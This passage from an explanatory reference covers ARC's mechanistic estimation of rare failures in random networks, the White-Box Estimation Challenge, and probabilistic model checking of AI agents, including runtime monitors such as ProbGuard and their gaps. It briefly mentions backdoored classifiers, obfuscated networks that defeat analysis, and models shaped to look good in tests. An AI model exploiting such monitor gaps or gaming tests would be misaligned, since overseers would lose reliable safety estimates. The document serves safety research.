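Defining mechanistic methods as those that use no random numbers would be too strict. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, points out that a mechanistic method may choose at random which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from them to the rest. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, but ARC can still test it on particular kinds of network, where it is usually clear whether a method counts as mechanistic.

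The second requirement is also weak for rare events. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 1,000 runs. Sampling has an average squared error of about 10⁻¹², while always answering "zero" has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so a useless answer can meet the requirement. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every possible network would do far better on trained ones, which have much more structure to exploit.

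The principle is only that a good explanation exists, and it includes no method for finding one. In another version, a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the weights change, using at most a constant multiple of the training time. Even if this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider the added cost small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### Estimates for random networks

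ARC began with networks that have random weights, since these have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers without attention. The aim is to calculate a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

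The method estimates the distribution of values in the network layer by layer. If the input to a ReLU node is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the node's mean output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Each value in the next layer is a weighted sum of such outputs, so its mean is the same weighted sum of their means. The method also has to track how the nodes vary together, because this determines the standard deviations in the next layer.

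After the first layer of ReLU nodes, the values no longer follow an exact bell curve. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network but takes much more computation.

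For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm matches the average squared error of sampling while using about $n$ times less computation, where $n$ is the number of nodes per layer. The theorem applies to wide networks and small error tolerances, and it assumes that each node applies a polynomial instead of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 nodes wide, using the same amount of computation for both methods, the algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

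These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to a lack of optimisation for the hardware.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it stayed better than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

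Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which took slightly more computation than ordinary training. In the long term, this approach could be useful because an estimate could include, from the start of training, the probability of a disaster that may be too rare to appear in ordinary training.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies a similar idea to problems outside neural networks, where the goal is to estimate the average of a product of random terms. One example is a random 3-SAT puzzle, the kind that Katz and colleagues used to show that exact verification is hard. Each clause has the value 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise, so the average of the clauses' product is the share of assignments that solve the puzzle. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the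 result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. It roughly matches sampling on this problem and on the overlap of random half-spaces, which is the chance that all the ReLU nodes in a layer are active at once. It does not yet match sampling on a third problem, the permanents of random matrices.

All these results are estimates, as this reference uses the term. The theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds the error averaged over random networks, but the error for an individual network can be much larger. The bound also doesn't cover weights chosen deliberately to mislead the estimator.

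### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The weakness in deep networks led ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd to launch the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average output of each node in the last layer. AIcrowd multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget used, counting any share below half as half, and the lowest score wins. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

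Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 nodes. The best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

For *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed participants' published methods with help from a language model. In such deep networks, errors in the estimated means build up because they pass from layer to layer without shrinking. The census reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes of memory.

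The leading published entries replaced random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set of about 66,000 directions. In one team's tests, random inputs gave more than twice the squared error of such a set. Many entries also identified nodes that are almost always on or off and simplified the calculation for them.

The same team also cut the cumulant method's squared error at layer 32 by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The calculation was more useful for correcting the final estimate. The team did this by comparing a sampled result at layer 9 with a calculated one, which reduced the estimate's squared error by about 18%. The survey covers only methods that contestants chose to publish, and many high-scoring entries have no public description.

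Phase 1 shows that the known mechanistic methods lose to sampling on deep networks, even with random weights. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good enough estimator exists. For Phase 2, AIcrowd switched to 16 layers of 1,024 nodes to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. A separate prize rewards the best algorithmic idea, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give preference to mechanistic methods.

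### From random networks to trained ones

Training adds structure that the current algorithms don't handle. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants are mostly small, so ignoring them causes little error. In a trained network, a few may matter a great deal. A layer of 1,000 nodes has about 170 million third-order cumulants and 42 billion fourth-order ones, too many for an algorithm to track. ARC plans for the explanation to identify the important ones and for another algorithm to update the explanation after every training step.

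ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained. However, *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which identifying a network's structure improves the estimate.

Cryptography provides another reason for the plan to watch training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would. A dishonest developer who scrambled a network this way could defeat any efficient analysis of the finished weights, but an observer who had followed the training might still know what the network had learned. Watching training doesn't help a customer who receives only the finished model, like the bank with the backdoored loan classifier.

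The work on random networks assumes a simple mathematical rule for drawing inputs, but no such rule exists for what people type into a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning the prompt distribution from examples while still analysing the model mechanistically. Its reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to look good in tests, whereas users' questions were not optimised to fool anyone. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

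The analysis must also cover the checker, because it estimates how often the checker flags an output. ARC imagines a checker made of several language models that investigate each output together, so the estimator would have to analyse those models as well. A more capable model might also produce harmful outputs that the checker accepts.

Nobody has yet produced a useful proof or estimate of this kind for a language model in everyday use. The largest model that Wu and Hilton tested had four layers, and they considered only one output token at a time. A developer could block an unwanted token, but the failures that worry Wu and Hilton involve long texts or sequences of actions in which no single token is harmful.

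## Rates for behaviour over many steps: probabilistic model checking

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or sending emails. It may call a language model hundreds of times, and one bad call can ruin the task. A claim about an agent therefore needs a rate for the whole task, and that rate depends on how failures at different steps are related.

### From one step to a whole task

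If each of $n$ steps fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If each of 200 steps fails independently 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a run is 18.1%. Without independence, the chance is at most $n \cdot e$, here 20%, because adding up the steps' failure rates counts every failed run at least once. It could be as low as 0.1%, if the same runs fail at every step.

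The upper limit $n \cdot e$ holds only if $e$ bounds each step's failure rate in actual use. A rate measured on fresh prompts may be far too low for step 150, when the model's input includes a long record of its own earlier actions.

To keep the task's failure rate below 1% over 200 steps, $e$ must be at most 1 in 20,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes 60,000 clean steps. That is the number of steps in 300 clean runs of the whole task, which support the same claim. Testing steps separately therefore doesn't reduce the number of steps needed here, and whole runs test the steps in realistic contexts.

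In practice, errors come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If errors were independent at that 4.8% rate, 37% of 20-step stretches would be free of errors. With clustering, 54% would be error-free if the agent starts from a correct step, but the stretches that do contain errors would tend to contain more of them.

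*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in chains of 20 dependent tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, so it would pass 35% of the chains if failures were independent. It actually passed 72.7%, although the grading of chains skipped some intermediate checks. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law.

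Limiting the context for each step can make steps behave more alike. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), separate model calls each handled one move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, and the error rate per move stayed nearly constant as the puzzle grew.

### Markov chains and temporal logic

A discrete-time Markov chain is a simple way to model both clustering and recovery. It has finitely many states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The next state depends only on the current one, as in the Markov process that C3LLM uses to choose its questions, but here the chain describes the system under test.

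The following invented chain describes an agent that sometimes makes a slip, which it may correct before harm results. The states "done" and "forbidden" are final.

| Current state | To working | To slip | To done | To forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Slip | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

Requirements on such a chain are usually written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the requirement "with probability at least 0.99, the system finishes without entering a forbidden state" becomes

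$$P_{\ge 0.99}\,[\,\neg\text{forbidden}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{done}\,],$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The agent must eventually finish to satisfy this formula. A weaker formula could require only that it never enter a forbidden state, and an agent that loops forever without doing anything would satisfy that one.

Let $w$ and $s$ be the chances of finishing safely from the working and slip states. Each is an average over the possible next states:

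$$w = 0.90w + 0.02s + 0.08, \qquad s = 0.50w + 0.40s.$$

The second equation gives $s = \tfrac{5}{6}w$. Substituting this into the first gives $w = 0.96$ and $s = 0.80$, so the agent fails the 0.99 requirement. To meet it at the same slip rate, the agent would have to recover from about 24 in 25 slips instead of five in six.

Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, solve the same kind of equations for much larger chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a standard matrix formula. If $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states and $R$ contains those of moving directly to "done", the chances of finishing are

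$$(I-Q)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix gives the average number of steps the agent spends in each state. In the example, a run that starts in the working state spends 12 steps there and 0.4 in the slip state. Multiplying by the exit probabilities gives 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 for "done" and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for "forbidden". A similar formula handles a step limit, and with at most 20 steps the chance of finishing safely drops to 78%.

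### Checking a model that plans manufacturing steps

For a language model that only writes text, the chain's probabilities can come directly from the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* does this for a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The input describes one of 7,840 possible parts by six features, such as its geometry and surface finish, and the output is a sequence of operations such as milling, drilling and grinding. The researchers tested eight versions of the model, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data.

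Each part has its own chain. A state is the text so far, as in BEAVER's answer tree, and every token with a probability of at least 0.5% leads to a new state. The remaining probability goes to a final state called "low probability", as does any path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000. Plans that break the output grammar go to a second final state, and plans that exceed 20 tokens go to a third. Text only gets longer, so the chain has no loops, and PRISM can solve it in one pass from the end to the beginning.

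Suppose the requirement is that the model completes a plan with its operations in a permitted order. If $p$ is the chain's probability of doing so, the model's true probability lies between

$$p \quad\text{and}\quad p + P(\text{low probability}) + P(\text{too long}).$$

As in BEAVER, the upper bound counts every omitted path as meeting the requirement. Plans that broke the grammar don't count toward it, because no continuation can repair them.

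| Share of data used for training | Test accuracy, greedy decoding | Average proven probability of a complete plan | Parts with a proven probability of at least 90% of correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 100% |

The version trained on 15% of the data got every test part right under greedy decoding. But its accuracy would be the same whether it gave the right token a probability of 51% or 99% at each step. If a plan has ten tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 90%, greedy decoding always produces the plan, but sampling produces it only 35% of the time. The other samples may be acceptable alternatives or mistakes, and test accuracy doesn't show which.

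In the chains for the 15% version, an average of 9.3% of the probability went to the low-probability state. The researchers treat this as a hidden risk, but nobody has shown that the plans in that state violate anything. All the complete plans in those chains had the right order, so the average rate of misordered plans could be anywhere from zero to 9.3%.

To narrow such intervals, the researchers repeatedly expanded the most probable omitted branches. After five rounds on a sample of 50 parts, the median unresolved probability fell from 9.0% to 6.7% for the 15% version. It fell only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version, because that model spreads its probability over a huge number of unlikely plans.

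When a chain contains a violation, the method can find the most probable one. If each transition has length $-\ln p$, a path's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the most probable violation is the shortest path to a bad plan, and a standard route-finding algorithm finds it. For one part, the 1% version had a 0.35% chance of producing a plan that began with grinding, a finishing operation, before the part had its basic shape. An engineer can inspect that plan, which greedy decoding would never have shown.

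Temperature also affected the results. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, at least 97% of parts were above the 90% threshold at temperatures up to 1.0, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3.

The researchers also applied the method to a larger model that writes chemical formulas as text. Its chains averaged about 13,000 states, and building and solving one took nearly nine minutes. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no complete, chemically valid molecule.

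### Learning a chain from an agent's logs

An agent's next state also depends on its surroundings, such as whether a test passes or a website responds. The model's token probabilities don't include these, so researchers estimate the chain from records of earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robots and self-driving cars in simulators. An earlier version was titled *Pro2Guard* (2025).

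In one example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination of these facts is a state. If the logs contain 184 moves out of one state and 31 of them turn the stove on, the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%. ProbGuard adds a small count to every move so that one missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero. While the robot works, ProbGuard looks up the chance that it will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold.

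Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Monitor | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the robot if its chance of staying safe is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the model at the same threshold | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings seem useful, but the probabilities behind them are not guaranteed. Each chain was learned from 30 runs, whereas the researchers calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. In the driving tests, the monitor warned of every violation in advance, but with a threshold of 0.7 it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Intervening also changes the robot's behaviour, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs may not describe the monitored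 robot.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models an agent's behaviour as a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their random results. A model checker can then compute the highest or lowest probability of an outcome over all possible ways of choosing. AgentGuard updates the model while the agent runs. Koohestani demonstrates the system on a program that repairs software bugs. Developers must define the states by hand.

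Its successor, *TriCEGAR*, learns the states from logs. Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) train a decision tree to predict the agent's next tool from facts about its situation, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. They plan to split states that turn out to be too coarse, but have not built that part yet. Their prototype reports the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, both of which assume the most favourable choices. A safety claim would need the highest probability of failure. The prototype also treats any transition missing from the logs as impossible, so it can't predict a failure that requires such a transition.

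### A correct answer about the wrong chain

Model checkers can solve a small Markov chain almost exactly. Estimating the chain's probabilities from logs introduces a larger error, which shrinks as the logs grow. If the agent doesn't behave like the chain, neither a precise solution nor more logs will correct the resulting error.

Suppose a coding agent has a state called "test failed", and the logs contain one repair attempt per run, half of them successful. The chain gives every attempt a 50% chance of success, so ten failures in a row should happen about once in 1,000 cases. But perhaps the agent always fixes half of the bugs at the first attempt and can never fix the other half. Ten failures in a row then happen half the time. More logs of the same kind would confirm the 50% success rate but would not correct the prediction for ten failures. Splitting the state into easy and hard bugs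 would correct it, if the logs contain anything that tells them apart.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests for this problem. One checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one helps to predict the next. The other compares the predicted and observed times to success. On 15 synthetic sets of runs in which the previous state did matter, the first test rejected the simple chain every time, but the second never did. A chain can therefore predict when an agent succeeds and still misrepresent the steps it takes to get there. All the runs used to validate the method were synthetic, and passing both tests wouldn't rule out that the next state depends on states further back.

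### Bounds that allow any dependence

Another option is to assume nothing about how failures are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) considers an agent that removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and B is sensitive only when the tool works, so the chance is 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%.

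For longer runs, finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each new event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only single events and pairs, which gives an upper bound on the worst case. They tested this method on short sequences of computer commands with randomly chosen risk levels. Their monitor blocked every sequence whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, while a version that assumed events were independent missed 4% to 17% of them, depending on the limit. The bound assumes that the tools' failure rates are correct and that an attacker can't change them.

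The worst-case bound also weakens over long runs, for the same reason as $n \cdot e$. If an agent merges 200 files that each have a 0.5% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. A monitor that used this bound would block the agent whatever the limit was.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of reasoning to AI's effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm. In the invented chain above, the transition table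 is the world model, the PCTL formula is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier.

The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs about AI in the physical world would at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. Even if a world model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.1 percentage points, its prediction for a whole 200-step run can be off by about 18 points, because small errors accumulate by the same formula as independent failures.

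Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They don't require a complete model of the world, and the detail needed depends on the specification and on where the AI will operate. They also say the model should be cautious where possible, allowing for more outcomes than will really occur. In the invented chain, suppose the chance of a slip is between 1% and 3% per step instead of exactly 2%. The chance of finishing safely is then between 94.1% and 98.0%, and the lower figure is a valid guarantee if the true slip rate stays between 1% and 3%.

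*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that agents can learn world models suitable for formal analysis. It points to recent methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original. But a measurement made in familiar situations may not hold after the agent changes its behaviour or meets an adversary.

Ranges also can't account for a kind of harm that the model leaves out. Such omissions are easier to avoid for a robot in a closed workshop than for an assistant that writes and runs its own programs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues already met this difficulty with ordinary computer commands. Their method needs a rule for what each tool does to the data, and nobody can write those rules in advance for programs the agent hasn't written yet.
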